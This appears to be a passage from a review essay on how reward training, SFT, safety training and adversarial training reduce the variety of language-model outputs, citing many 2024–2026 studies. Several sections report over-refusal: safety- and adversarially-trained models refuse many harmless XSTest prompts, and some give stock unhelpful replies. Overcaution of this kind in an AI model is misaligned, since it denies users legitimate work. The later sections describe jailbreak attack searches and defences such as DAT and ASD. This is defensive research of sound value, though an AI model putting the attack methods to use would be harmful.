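With a weak penalty, even slightly unequal rewards produce a single peak. At β = 0.001, which the paper describes as a common setting, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes an answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as one that was equally likely before training. Equal rewards can also leave a single peak if the earlier model strongly favoured one answer, because reward training preserves the odds between equally rewarded answers at any value of β. In the table, openings B and C stay at 3 to 2 throughout.

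If the rarer of two answers has the higher reward, which one dominates depends on β, the strength of the penalty. In one example, the likelier answer had a reward of 0.75, and an answer about seven times rarer had a reward of 1.0. The two are equally likely when β is about 0.13. A stronger penalty favours the likelier answer and a weaker one favours the better-rewarded answer, so only a narrow range of β keeps both.

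To test this on a language model, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number and 0 for anything else. Across several values of β, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the model had favoured from the start. The formula can explain the runs that settled on 1 if the original preference was strong enough, but not the minority that settled on 2, because the target never makes the originally less likely of two equally rewarded answers the more likely one.

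The course of training may explain the rest. In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) start from the fact that a model learns from an answer only when it produces that answer. In their simplified account, the push on each answer is its probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the current average reward. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 50% and 30%, and wrong answers make up the remaining 20%. If correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong answers get 0, the average reward is 0.8. Both correct answers then have an advantage of 0.2, but the pushes on them are 0.10 and 0.06. The more common answer becomes more likely relative to the other, so the ratio between their pushes is larger at the next step. A chance imbalance early in training could therefore determine which answer the model ends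 up favoring.

This collapse may not be inevitable, although Sinha and colleagues call it that. In their equation, the drift slows as wrong answers disappear, because the advantages of the correct ones shrink towards zero. A KL penalty also opposes the drift. But they did see the effect in practice on a grid with four equally rewarded peaks, where a standard reinforcement learning method put most of its probability on one peak, even with a bonus for randomness.

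*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that a weak penalty does further damage when a model cannot match the ideal target exactly. With pass-or-fail rewards, that target is the earlier model with its wrong answers removed, and training can only reach imperfect approximations of it. For example, one version might give varied answers, be right 98% of the time and have moved 0.7 nats from the earlier model, while another repeats one reliable answer, is right 99.9% of the time and has moved 5 nats. The varied version scores higher when the penalty weight β is 0.01 (0.973 to 0.949), but the repetitive one scores higher when β is 0.001 (0.994 to 0.979). This is a qualitative prediction, and the paper does not show how often real models face such a choice.

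The theory describes where reward training leads if it runs long enough, but real runs stop earlier. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning had no KL penalty, the condition under which the theory predicts the most narrowing, yet it removed only 7% of the variety when applied directly to the base model. Karouzos and colleagues found a much larger effect in one case where the reward bore directly on the task. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, reinforcement learning reduced the Instruct model's variety by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's.

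### Raters who prefer the familiar

The formula amplifies whatever the reward favours, even if only a small majority of raters prefer it. Developers usually fit reward models so that the difference in reward between two answers equals the log-odds that a rater prefers the first to the second. If 55% of raters prefer stories with happy endings, the reward gap is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. A model that initially wrote happy and sad endings equally often would, after training, write happy ones 88% of the time at β = 0.1 and 99.9% of the time at β = 0.03. It would reproduce the raters' 55 to 45 split only at β = 1.

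*Verbalized Sampling*, a 2026 paper by Zhang and colleagues, argues that raters share one such preference across nearly all subjects, which it calls typicality bias. Psychologists have long found that people like things they have met before and judge easily processed text to be truer and better. The paper models a rating as the answer's true usefulness plus α times the logarithm of its probability under a base model, a stand-in for how familiar the text is. Substituting this reward into the formula gives

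π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^γ · exp(true usefulness/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which shifts probability from unlikely answers to likely ones even when all are equally useful. If the four story openings were equally good and γ were 2, their probabilities would go from 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% to 53%, 30%, 13% and 3%, and the effective number of openings would fall from 3.6 to 2.9. At γ = 5 it would be 1.8. This is like lowering the temperature, except that it applies to whole answers and is built into the model. It matters most for fiction and jokes, where many answers are about equally good and familiarity can determine which ones the model favors.

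To test for this bias, the researchers used HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people rated separately for correctness and helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. The answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability also tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, with an estimated α of 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another.

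The sign of α is better established than its size. The estimate used the average log-probability per token, but the formula needs the log-probability of the whole answer, so inserting 0.57 would not show how much a real model narrows. Two equally correct answers may also differ in clarity or completeness, so some of the apparent preference for familiar text could be a preference for better writing.

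### Examples from few sources

SFT has no reward to amplify, but it can narrow a model through its examples. It trains the model to make each example answer as likely as possible. If the data contain one answer per prompt, a model that fitted them perfectly would give that answer every time. Real models instead learn the general style of the examples, which varies little if one or two other models wrote them all.

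Karouzos and colleagues attribute the steep loss in Olmo 3's Think version to this, since its SFT answers came from two related models. After SFT, Think kept only 36% of the base model's variety on GSM8K, where most problems have one obvious method, but 54% on harder geometry problems. By the end of training it had lost 78% on PRISM, a set of questions on which people's values differ. The Instruct version's broader examples seem to have delayed the loss more than prevented it, since Instruct finished with no more variety than Think. The two versions also differ in other ways, including the kind of answer and the starting model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of broader examples.

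### Elias, the lighthouse keeper

Small sets of preference data may also have an outsized effect. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) tried to trace one case of sameness to the training data. They gave five bare requests, such as "Write a story", to Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model that reasons before answering. Each model answered each request 1,000 times, producing 20,000 stories totaling 12.8 million words.

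Another model extracted the characters' first names, their professions and the settings. Hamilton and Mimno kept the words that at least half the models used, then cut the list where frequency dropped sharply. Eleven words remained, and 88.3% of the stories contained at least one. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2% of stories, "keeper" in 48.1%, "Elias" in 26.5%, "Mara" in 16.7% and "Elara" in 13.1%. The other six were clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor. More than half of Claude's stories had the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

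They compared these frequencies with 2,700 English novels published between 2007 and 2021, and with fiction from the two main phases of OLMo 3's training. The table gives occurrences per million words.

| Word | Model stories | Novels | Fiction in pretraining | Fiction in post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | 5,200 | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
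| keeper | 1,495 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |

The eleven words were far less common in every collection than in the models' own stories. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in OLMo 3's post-training data contained any of them. The share of stories that did rose with each training stage, from 3.0% in the SFT data to 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. It was 13.8% in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset from which OLMo 3 took only 341 stories. Hamilton and Mimno conclude that a few examples, combined with powerful training methods, can shape most of what a model writes.

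The formula shows how that could happen. If a model wrote such stories 4% of the time before reward training, raising the share to 88% would multiply the odds by about 180. At β = 0.03, that takes a reward advantage of only 0.16, so even a slight preference for lighthouses could be enough if the reward favoured them consistently.

The evidence for this explanation is correlational, because the researchers did not retrain a model without these stories. They also looked only at the preferred answer in each preference pair, so raters may have favored lighthouse stories, or the words may have been equally common in the rejected answers. The link is strongest for the names, while "lighthouse" is only about twice as common in the post-training fiction as in the pretraining fiction, and "keeper" is rarer.

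The most common character names also differ sharply between models. Gemini used "Elias" about 10,800 times per million words and Claude used it 9 times, while "Mara" appeared mostly in GPT's output and "Elara" in OLMo's. The four models overlap more in using a lighthouse than in the names they give characters. Only OLMo's training data are public, so the claim that similar data shaped the other three is a guess.

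### Does the sameness begin in pretraining?

Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that models learn the answers they give most often in pretraining, and that fine-tuning only reveals and strengthens them. They sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 models. The answers were already very similar after SFT, and the prompts with the most similar answers then still had the most similar answers after later stages. However, the prompts came from a set already known to produce similar answers, and later training still had a noticeable effect. In the smaller Tulu model, DPO raised the average similarity from 0.71 to 0.80, which removed about a third of the remaining distance between answers.

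Their main evidence comes from metaphors. They fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none about the five topics they later tested (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope). The fine-tuned model then wrote 100 metaphors per topic. On average, the most common image for each topic accounted for 39% of its metaphors. The model usually compared time to a river, although no training example had compared time to anything.

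Next they added one example per topic and trained again. When the example used the model's most common image, that image rose to between 48% and 92% of the metaphors, depending on the topic. When it used the sixth most common image, that image stayed at between 1% and 12%. A single deliberately odd example, such as time as a sandwich, had no effect, but the model learned the sandwich after five to seven copies. SFT can therefore introduce a new dominant image, but this takes more repetition, which large training sets can easily supply.

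Base models can also converge without any fine-tuning. Given a plain opening ("Here is a metaphor about time"), they produced many different images, including a rubber band and a worm. When the researchers put the words "Sure! Happy to help." in front of this opening, Llama's base model called time a river in 87% of cases, while the base versions of Olmo 3 and Qwen3 called it a thief in 85% and 76%. Convergence was weaker on other topics, such as nostalgia, where the most common image made up 16% to 31% of the metaphors.

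This seems to conflict with the much greater variety that Karouzos and colleagues measured in base models, since errors explain only part of that variety. Both findings can hold if a base model contains many ways of writing, some conventional and some not, and the prompt determines which one it uses. Post-training then makes one conventional way the default. On that view, the base model already contained both the favourite answers and the variety, and post-training still caused the loss that users notice.

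One of the study's tests supports this reading. The researchers showed Llama's base model three example metaphors before asking for one about time. After three stock metaphors, 82% of its answers compared time to a river and 1% used something other than a river or a thief. After three less conventional ones, 27% used a river and 71% used neither, spread over 26 images. The examples also influence which image becomes most common. For three of the five topics, Llama's most common image after fine-tuning differed from the base model's most common image after the assistant-style opening. For nostalgia, it changed from a time machine to a photograph.

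Fortier and colleagues infer that diversifying the SFT data may not solve the problem, but they added only a few examples at a time rather than changing the data broadly. They also fine-tuned only one base model and did not examine its pretraining data in any detail. A preliminary check suggested that how often an image appears in that data does not by itself predict whether a model will use it often. The image of time as a river is a human cliché that a model could easily learn from books, but "Elara" almost never occurs in the novels that Hamilton and Mimno examined, so pretraining is a less convincing explanation for that name.

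### How safety training could add to the narrowing

A reward for good prose would narrow a model in the same way as a reward for harmlessness, and neither familiar-sounding answers nor examples from two teacher models have anything to do with safety. But a safety objective could also narrow a model in these ways. Suppose the four story openings are equally good, but B is a murder scene and the reward model scores it 0.1 lower for being dark. B's probability falls from 30% to 14% at β = 0.1 and to 1.5% at β = 0.03, where the model would almost stop writing murder scenes without ever refusing to write one.

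In this example the other three openings keep their odds of 4 to 2 to 1. A safety reward that affects only dark material should therefore reduce the range of subjects without making the remaining stories more alike. They would become more alike if the reward also favoured one especially gentle kind of story. Hamilton and Mimno raise this possibility for the lighthouse stories. Many stories in OLMo 3's post-training data contain adult content or copyrighted characters, and training to avoid these may push the model towards the most innocuous examples. They leave this idea to future work. The highest share of stories with the eleven words that they found, 22.8%, was in a safety dataset, but it contained only 101 stories.

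Training a model on one kind of judgement can also change its judgements on other subjects. Dierking and colleagues trained models to favour one side of everyday dilemmas, such as individual choice over loyalty to the group, with no safety objective. Under SFT, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, including those about work and family, which the researchers had kept out of training. With DPO and RLHF, the effect grew as the KL penalty weakened.

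The models also became worse at arguing for the other side when told to. Only a small share of these failures were refusals. In most of them, the models could no longer tell which of two answers expressed the view they had been asked to take. If the effects of safety training spread in the same way, a model might lose some of its ability to write a convincing villain while still agreeing to try, and counting refusals would not reveal the loss.

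## How much of the narrowing comes from safety training?

The available studies do not measure how much of the lost variety comes from safety training. Most studies of variety compare models that differ in many ways besides safety, and those that change mainly the safety training measure refusals, helpfulness or other skills instead of variety. In the Olmo 3 models, however, safety and variety often changed independently, which makes it doubtful that safety training is the main cause.

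### Two claims that blame safety

A base model and its chat version differ in helpfulness, style and format as well as safety, so comparing them cannot show what safety training did. Yet Dhingra writes that sameness in creative output is "widely attributed to alignment and post-training procedures driven by safety objectives", and cites three studies. None of them changed the safety training while keeping the rest of the training fixed:

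- Kirk and colleagues (2024) compared SFT with RLHF on tasks such as summarisation, where the reward came from people's preferences between summaries.
- Moon and colleagues (2025) compared essays by models with essays by people. Each further essay added less that was new when a model had written it.
- Padmakumar and He (2024) compared essays that people wrote with help from a base model or from an aligned one. The essays written with the aligned model were more alike in meaning.

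If anything, the summarisation result counts against the claim that safety training causes the narrowing, because RLHF narrowed the output even though it rewarded summary quality rather than safety. Dhingra's paper explicitly leaves aside where variation comes from. It also notes that standard training pursues safety and factual correctness together, so comparing finished models cannot separate their effects.

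Rios-Sialer makes a broader claim, that post-training alignment "actively reduces diversity". The evidence is again a comparison of base models with aligned ones, which supports the claim if "alignment" means all of post-training. Rios-Sialer also calls for research on making AI safe without making it homogeneous. This suggests that safety itself reduces diversity, but the comparisons do not show that. Rios-Sialer also describes alignment as only a secondary source of homogeneity, added to a pretraining process that already favours the most common patterns in the data.

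### Safety and variety at each stage of Olmo 3

If safety training caused most of the narrowing, models should lose variety at the points in training where they become safer. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the published versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model gave harmful help. Each version was given 436 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench and 1,200 from AILuminate, and a Claude model judged the responses.

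The table lists these unsafe rates alongside the mean embedding distances that Karouzos and colleagues measured between 16 stories written from the same prompt. Neither paper makes this comparison.

| Copy of Olmo 3 | Unsafe answers, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe answers, AILuminate | Distance between stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% | 0.540 |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% | 0.240 |
| Think, after DPO | 12.2% | 18.2% | 0.205 |
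| Think, finished | 7.6% | 15.3% | 0.199 |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% | 0.276 |
| Instruct, after DPO | 5.3% | 8.9% | 0.225 |
| Instruct, finished | 3.9% | 9.8% | 0.202 |
| RL-Zero, instruction following | 10.3% | 13.9% | 0.546 |
| RL-Zero, general | 55.7% | 59.3% | 0.523 |

Unsafe answers and the variety of stories both fell steeply in the first round of SFT, which is consistent with safety training causing the narrowing. But this round also taught the model nearly everything else an assistant does, so the figures would look much the same if safety training had played no part.

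The later stages fit less well with the idea that safety training causes the narrowing. DPO made the stories more alike on both routes while making unsafe answers more common. Instruct's SFT, which started from the Think SFT model, reduced unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench from 8.9% to 3.0% while making the stories slightly more varied.

The RL-Zero models, which skipped SFT and DPO, show most clearly that the rate of harmful help can change with little change in the variety of a model's stories. The variant trained to follow instructions gave harmful help on SORRY-Bench about a quarter as often as the base model did, and its stories were just as varied. The general variant gave harmful help more often than the base model, and the variety of its stories barely changed.

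These figures measure how the models behave, not which training examples caused that behavior. Safety examples in the DPO data could have narrowed the stories even while other examples made the model more compliant. A low unsafe rate also doesn't necessarily mean that a model refuses, because a useless answer to a harmful request counts as safe. This may apply especially to the RL-Zero models, which skipped the usual refusal training.

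The rises at DPO are also fairly small. When Latif and colleagues reran the Instruct model's SFT checkpoint, its unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench was 3.9% instead of 3.0%. But the rate rose at DPO on both collections and both routes, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. The requests contained no jailbreaks, so the rates reflect ordinary refusal training, not resistance to attack.

### Studies that changed the safety training

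Adding safety data can make a model refuse far more often. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) compares small models trained on two versions of a public preference dataset, one with only helpfulness judgements and one that also included harmlessness judgements.

| Model | Unsafe prompts refused, helpfulness data only | Unsafe prompts refused, full data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0% | 61% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 1% | 44% |
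| OPT 2.7B | 1% | 62% |

The models trained on the full data were also more likely to give unhelpful stock replies, such as "I'm so sorry I don't understand what you were asking". Giving the same reply to many prompts reduces variety across prompts, but refusal rates don't measure whether the models' other answers have also become more alike.

Refusal training can also make a model refuse requests well outside the subject it was trained on. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful political requests. In one version, refusals of political prompts like those in the training data rose from 9% to 85%, and unsafe answers across a broader set of harmful prompts fell from 26% to 0.1%. But refusals of the harmless XSTest prompts also rose, from 2% to 74%. Safety training alone greatly reduced the range of requests the model answered. This is probably close to a worst case, since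 developers normally mix refusals with many more ordinary examples.

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) compares tool-using AI agents trained with DPO for helpfulness, for safety, or for both. These are most of the versions that a test of output variety would need. Across all of them, gains in safety went with proportional losses in helpfulness (R² = 0.77), and agents trained for both at once followed the same trend.

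Some of the models that supplied the training data scored highly on both safety and helpfulness, so the task itself did not force this trade-off. These models often gathered information and then offered the user clear options without taking direct action. Safety training can therefore reduce helpfulness even when the training data include responses that are both safe and helpful. The experiment measured only safety and helpfulness, so it is unknown whether the agents' answers also became more alike.

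*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) compares the safety and helpfulness of two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini. Both had the same architecture, the same amount of safety training and the same other post-training data. One learned to refuse harmful requests, and the other learned safe completion, which means helping with the user's underlying aim while leaving out the dangerous details. Sampling stories from both would show whether refusal training narrows a model's outputs more than safe-completion training does. It would not show the effect of safety training as a whole, because both versions had it.

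Safety data could also affect harmless answers through the reward model. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compares reward models trained on judgements of helpfulness, harmlessness or both. Those trained on helpfulness did best on standard helpfulness tests, while those trained on harmlessness did better on adversarial tests, in which some answers look helpful but are misleading or imprecise. Judgements about harm had therefore changed how the reward models ranked answers to requests unrelated to harm. Reward training amplifies small differences in reward, so such a change could make a language model's stories more or less varied, depending on which stories received higher rewards.

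### Leaving safety data out of an open recipe

Because the Olmo training data are published, researchers can remove the safety examples and train again. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeated the DPO stage of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 model, leaving out one of eight kinds of data each time. Each prompt's label identified whether the example concerned safety.

The study was about introspection, a model's ability to report on its own internal states. The model's detection score, its rate of correct detections minus its rate of false alarms, was 14.4 points with all the training data and 11.5 without the safety data. Leaving out any one of the other kinds of data gave scores between 8.3 and 14.2, give or take about 2 points, so safety data mattered no more for this skill than most other kinds. The study did not measure diversity, but sampling stories from the same retrained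 models would show how much the safety examples in DPO contribute to the narrowing.

Latif and colleagues tested the reverse by adding safety training to VibeThinker-3B, a finished small reasoning model. They used 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts, rewarding the model for refusing the harmful ones and helping with the harmless ones. The share of SORRY-Bench requests it fulfilled fell from 38.5% to 19.0%, and it kept most of its accuracy in mathematics. This is reassuring about mathematics, but those problems have right answers, so a model could keep solving them while its stories became more alike.

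### Models that have lost their refusals

*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared released Gemma and Qwen chat models with modified versions that rarely refuse. The four models made 21,600 decisions on whether shares on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall, a task that none of them refused. Agreement across repeated samples stayed at 91–95% in every version. Qwen chose a one-week time horizon in about 95% of decisions before the modification and about 55% after, so that choice became much more varied. Both versions of Gemma chose one week almost every time. One narrow task with a few fixed options is poor evidence about creative writing. Removing refusals also does not necessarily undo everything else that safety training taught the model.

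### An experiment that would isolate the effect

A direct test would start from one base model and train four versions of it on the same helpfulness data. Two would also receive refusal data. One version with refusal data and one without would then go through adversarial training. Researchers would ask all four for stories and other harmless creative work. The distances in this table are invented to show how to read the result.

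| Version | Refusal data | Adversarial training | Distance between stories (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | no | no | 0.54 |
| Helpfulness only | no | no | 0.24 |
| Helpfulness and refusals | yes | no | 0.22 |
| Helpfulness and adversarial training | no | yes | 0.23 |
| All three | yes | yes | 0.18 |

In this example, the distance is 0.36 lower for the model with all three kinds of training than for the base model. Helpfulness training accounts for 0.30 of that drop (83%), refusal data for 0.02 (6%), and adversarial training for 0.04 (11%). Without refusal data, adversarial training lowers the distance by only 0.01, so most of its effect here depends on the refusal data.

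All versions should get the same amount of training. Those trained without refusals should get ordinary examples instead, and those without adversarial training should get the same number of extra steps on ordinary prompts. The same models should write the refusals and the helpful answers, because the number of sources also seems to affect variety. Each version needs several training runs, since a difference of 0.02 could easily be chance.

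Such an experiment does not need a full-sized training set. *Olmo 3* (2025) tested data mixtures using a base mix of 100,000 examples, less than a twentieth of the finished Instruct model's SFT data.

The researchers would also have to check that the versions differ in how they handle harmful requests. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, removed Olmo SFT examples that showed a particular trait, such as bold formatting or telling users that their feelings are valid. Retraining on the remaining data often had little effect on the trait. If the same is true of refusal, a model trained without refusal examples might still refuse often, and comparing it with the other versions would understate the effect of safety training.

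Studies of output diversity should count refusals separately. *Safety Instincts* (2025) reports that aligned models have lower entropy when they refuse a harmful request than when they give a harmful answer. If refusals of harmless story requests are similarly predictable, including them would lower the average entropy even if the stories had not changed.

If the researchers simply discarded the refusals, a version that refuses to write murder stories would be left with mostly gentler prompts, which may produce more or less varied stories for reasons unrelated to training. The researchers should therefore compare variety only on prompts that every version answered, and use the same number of stories from each version, because the maximum Vendi score rises with sample size. They would report as a loss of range the prompts that some versions refused.

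The shares would also depend on the order in which researchers added up the effects, as with SFT and DPO in Olmo 3. Refusal data might have a small effect after helpfulness training but a large one on a base model. Another version trained on refusals alone would show how much of the narrowing each kind of training could produce without the other.

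## Does adversarial training make a model's answers more alike?

Adversarial training can make a model repeat the same sentence whenever it refuses. Researchers do not seem to have tested whether it also makes stories and other harmless answers more alike. Studies of hardened models usually measure attack success, refusals of safe prompts, and knowledge. One recent study also counts how many different answers a model gives to harmful requests. Many hardened models refuse far more safe prompts than before but score almost as well on knowledge tests.

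### The inner search and the outer update

In adversarial training, a program searches for a change to a harmful request that makes the model likely to comply. Developers then adjust the model's weights so that it refuses the changed request. The updated model has different weak points, so the two steps repeat.

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, combine two terms in the loss, which is the quantity that training tries to lower. Let x be a harmful request, δ the change that the search makes to it, y a harmful answer and r a refusal. The loss is

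L = ln p(y | x + δ) − ln p(r | x + δ)

The search looks for the δ that maximizes L, and the update then changes the weights to lower L. The first term, the "away" loss, falls as the harmful answer becomes less likely, and the second, the "toward" loss, falls as the refusal becomes more likely.

Unlike the toward loss, the away loss has no lower limit. Suppose that under attack the refusal has a probability of 90% and the harmful answer 1%. Raising the refusal to 100% would lower the toward loss by only about 0.1. Cutting the harmful answer from 1% to 0.01% would lower the away loss by 4.6, and so would every further hundredfold cut. An earlier version of the method used thresholds to limit these losses, but Hu and colleagues removed them because the models became more robust without them.

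A model could do well on both terms by refusing everything. To prevent this, developers add a retain term, which penalises changes in the model's answers to ordinary prompts. Hu and colleagues use λ · KL(π₀ ‖ π), where π₀ is the model before hardening, π is the model in training and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They compute it on UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations.

The retain term is the main reason to expect ordinary answers to stay varied. If the hardened model did not diverge from the original at all, it would give every next token the same probability, and its answers would be just as varied. But training allows some divergence in exchange for robustness, and the retain term penalizes divergence only on text in the retain set. Hu and colleagues also capped training sequences at 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, so their penalty did not directly cover the later parts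 of a long story.

The retain term in the earlier version of the method rewarded the model for reproducing one reference answer per prompt, which can narrow the model's outputs in the same way as SFT. A KL penalty compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens, so it also penalizes the loss of alternatives that aren't in the reference answer.

### Versions of adversarial training

The main versions differ in what the inner search changes:

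- Continuous adversarial training changes the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens, not the words themselves. The search can follow gradients, which makes it much cheaper than trying out different wordings.
- Latent adversarial training changes the model's internal activations while it processes the prompt. Some variants look for changes that produce a particular harmful answer, and others suppress an internal signal linked to refusing.
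- Mixed adversarial training combines continuous changes with changes to the actual wording.
- Distributional adversarial training (DAT), the method that Hu and colleagues propose, broadens the set of requests before the search begins. A second language model writes many requests that could plausibly lead to a given harmful answer, and the training then applies continuous changes to them.

Circuit breaking trains a model to redirect the internal activations that normally lead to harmful text. It is meant to interrupt a harmful answer whatever prompt caused it. Unlike adversarial training, it does not involve a search for bad inputs.

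For DAT, Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 requests for each harmful behaviour in HarmBench's training set and kept the 16 per behaviour that worked best against the model, for a total of 1,600.

### Knowledge, refusals and robustness after hardening

Hu and colleagues then tested the hardened models on 100 other harmful behaviours with five kinds of attack. Their worst-case attack success rate is the share of behaviours for which at least one attack obtained a harmful answer. The table gives their results for Llama3-8B. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic subjects, and the XSTest column gives the share of safe prompts that the model answered.

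| Version of Llama3-8B | Worst-case attack success | XSTest | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 66.0% | 63.8% |
| Continuous | 88% | 46.4% | 63.7% |
| Latent | 94% | 44.4% | 61.9% |
| Mixed | 77% | 45.6% | 61.2% |
| Distributional (DAT) | 36% | 46.4% | 63.9% |
| Circuit breakers | 94% | 67.2% | 63.6% |

DAT left the MMLU score almost unchanged, but the model answered about 20 percentage points fewer safe prompts. Continuous adversarial training caused the same drop but produced a much less robust model than DAT did. Robustness alone therefore does not determine how many safe prompts a model stops answering.

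The circuit-breaker model's XSTest figure is not comparable with the others because its developers included XSTest in the training data. The model seems to have lost no safe answers on that test.

Results for a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, were similar. DAT reduced worst-case attack success from 100% to 18% and the share of safe prompts answered from 74.8% to 46.4%. The model's MMLU score fell by 1.6 points, and its score on a set of harder school science questions fell by 3.5.

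The size of the loss depends on how researchers run the test. When Akhondzadeh and two colleagues later tested the same Llama models, the original answered 80.0% of the safe prompts and the DAT version answered 42.4%. That drop of about 38 points is almost twice the 20-point drop Hu and colleagues had found. DAT also looked less robust in the later tests, mainly because attacks that use another model to rewrite the request succeeded much more often.

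### Changing the retain weight

Developers can choose how much of this loss to accept. Hu and colleagues trained several versions of Llama3-8B with different retain weights and numbers of search steps, then plotted each version's robustness against the share of safe XSTest prompts it answered. DAT had a better trade-off between the two than the earlier methods throughout. With settings that kept compliance close to the original model's, it was still about as robust as those methods.

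More varied training requests also made the model more robust without making it refuse more often. Increasing the number of generated requests per harmful behaviour from one to 16 cut the success rate of one kind of attack from 54% to 22%, while XSTest compliance stayed at around 40%.

Both results come from one kind of attack, in which a language model writes requests much as it did for DAT's training data. The trade-off could look worse for attacks less like the training data. The frontier also does not show variety. A higher retain weight should keep ordinary answers closer to the original model's in both variety and willingness to help, but Hu and colleagues did not sample several answers to each ordinary prompt.

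### Matching the model's own refusals

Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, measure response diversity, knowledge and refusals of safe prompts separately. They propose adversarial self-distillation (ASD), which replaces the prescribed refusal with the model's own way of refusing. Each round has four steps:

1. A set of attacks produces changed versions of harmful requests that succeed against the current model.
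2. The model in training, the student, answers a changed request.
3. A frozen copy of the same model, the teacher, receives the original request, which it normally refuses.
4. At each token of the student's answer, the training compares the two models' probabilities for the next token and moves the student's towards the teacher's.

Only answers that a judge model rates as harmful count towards this part of the loss. At the end of the round, the student becomes the next teacher and the attacks start again. The researchers report results after five rounds for Qwen2.5-14B and seven for Llama-3-8B, where they also told the teacher that the request was harmful. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) uses a similar pairing, training a model to respond to a jailbreak with the refusal it would give to the direct request.

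The choice of training target affects how varied a model's refusals are. Suppose a model refuses a plain harmful request in four ways, with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. If the target is the first refusal alone, the loss is −ln 0.4, or 0.92, and it reaches zero only when the model gives that refusal every time. If the target is the teacher's distribution, the loss is zero when the attacked model produces the same four refusals with the same probabilities. Training on one template therefore pushes the model towards a single answer, while matching the teacher preserves the teacher's variety.

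### How varied are the hardened models' answers?

To measure diversity, Akhondzadeh and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each of 100 harmful requests at temperature 1 and counted the distinct texts among all 100,000. The table shows these counts alongside their other results.

| Model | Worst-case attack success | MMLU | Safe XSTest prompts answered | Different answers in 100,000 | Share of the most common answer |
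|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 100% | 78.9% | 84.0% | 99,699 | 0.03% |
| with DAT | 44% | 77.3% | 50.0% | 268 | 99.66% |
| with ASD | 14% | 78.2% | 31.2% | 99,981 | 0.01% |
| with DAT, then ASD | 1% | 75.5% | 35.2% | 77 | 99.89% |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 100% | 63.8% | 80.0% | 67,289 | 2.37% |
| with DAT | 47% | 63.1% | 42.4% | 161 | 99.74% |
| with latent training | 96% | 61.9% | 52.8% | 93,916 | 0.78% |
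| with circuit breakers | 98% | 63.6% | 79.2% | 91,614 | 0.56% |
| with ASD | 8% | 63.3% | 44.0% | 72,999 | 4.75% |

DAT made both models repeat one answer more than 99% of the time, while ASD produced slightly more varied answers than the original models did. A model can therefore become much harder to jailbreak without giving identical refusals. ASD did not restore variety to the Qwen model already trained with DAT. The teacher was that same DAT model, whose refusals were nearly all the same.

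The 100 requests behind these counts were harmful ones, worded plainly with no attack added, so most of the answers were presumably refusals. Users lose little if a model always refuses such requests in the same words. The drop from 99,699 answers to 268 is therefore not evidence that DAT makes a model's stories more alike.

Counting different texts is also a crude measure of diversity, because two answers that differ by one word count as two. By this measure, 1,000 versions of the same lighthouse story would score as highly as 1,000 unrelated stories. The high counts for ASD show that the model did not just repeat one fixed sentence, but its refusals may all have meant the same thing.

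The probabilities behind these answers changed in the same way. Akhondzadeh and colleagues measured the log-probability each model gave to a fixed set of texts as answers to plain harmful requests. In Qwen, DAT raised the log-probability of the model's own stock refusal by 4.0 nats per token. It lowered that of other, generic refusals by 45.5 nats per token, which makes each token, on average, more than 10¹⁹ times less likely, and that of harmful answers by 105.8. ASD raised the log-probability of the model's own typical refusals by 1.0 nats per token and that of generic ones by 0.75, and lowered that of harmful answers by 0.8.

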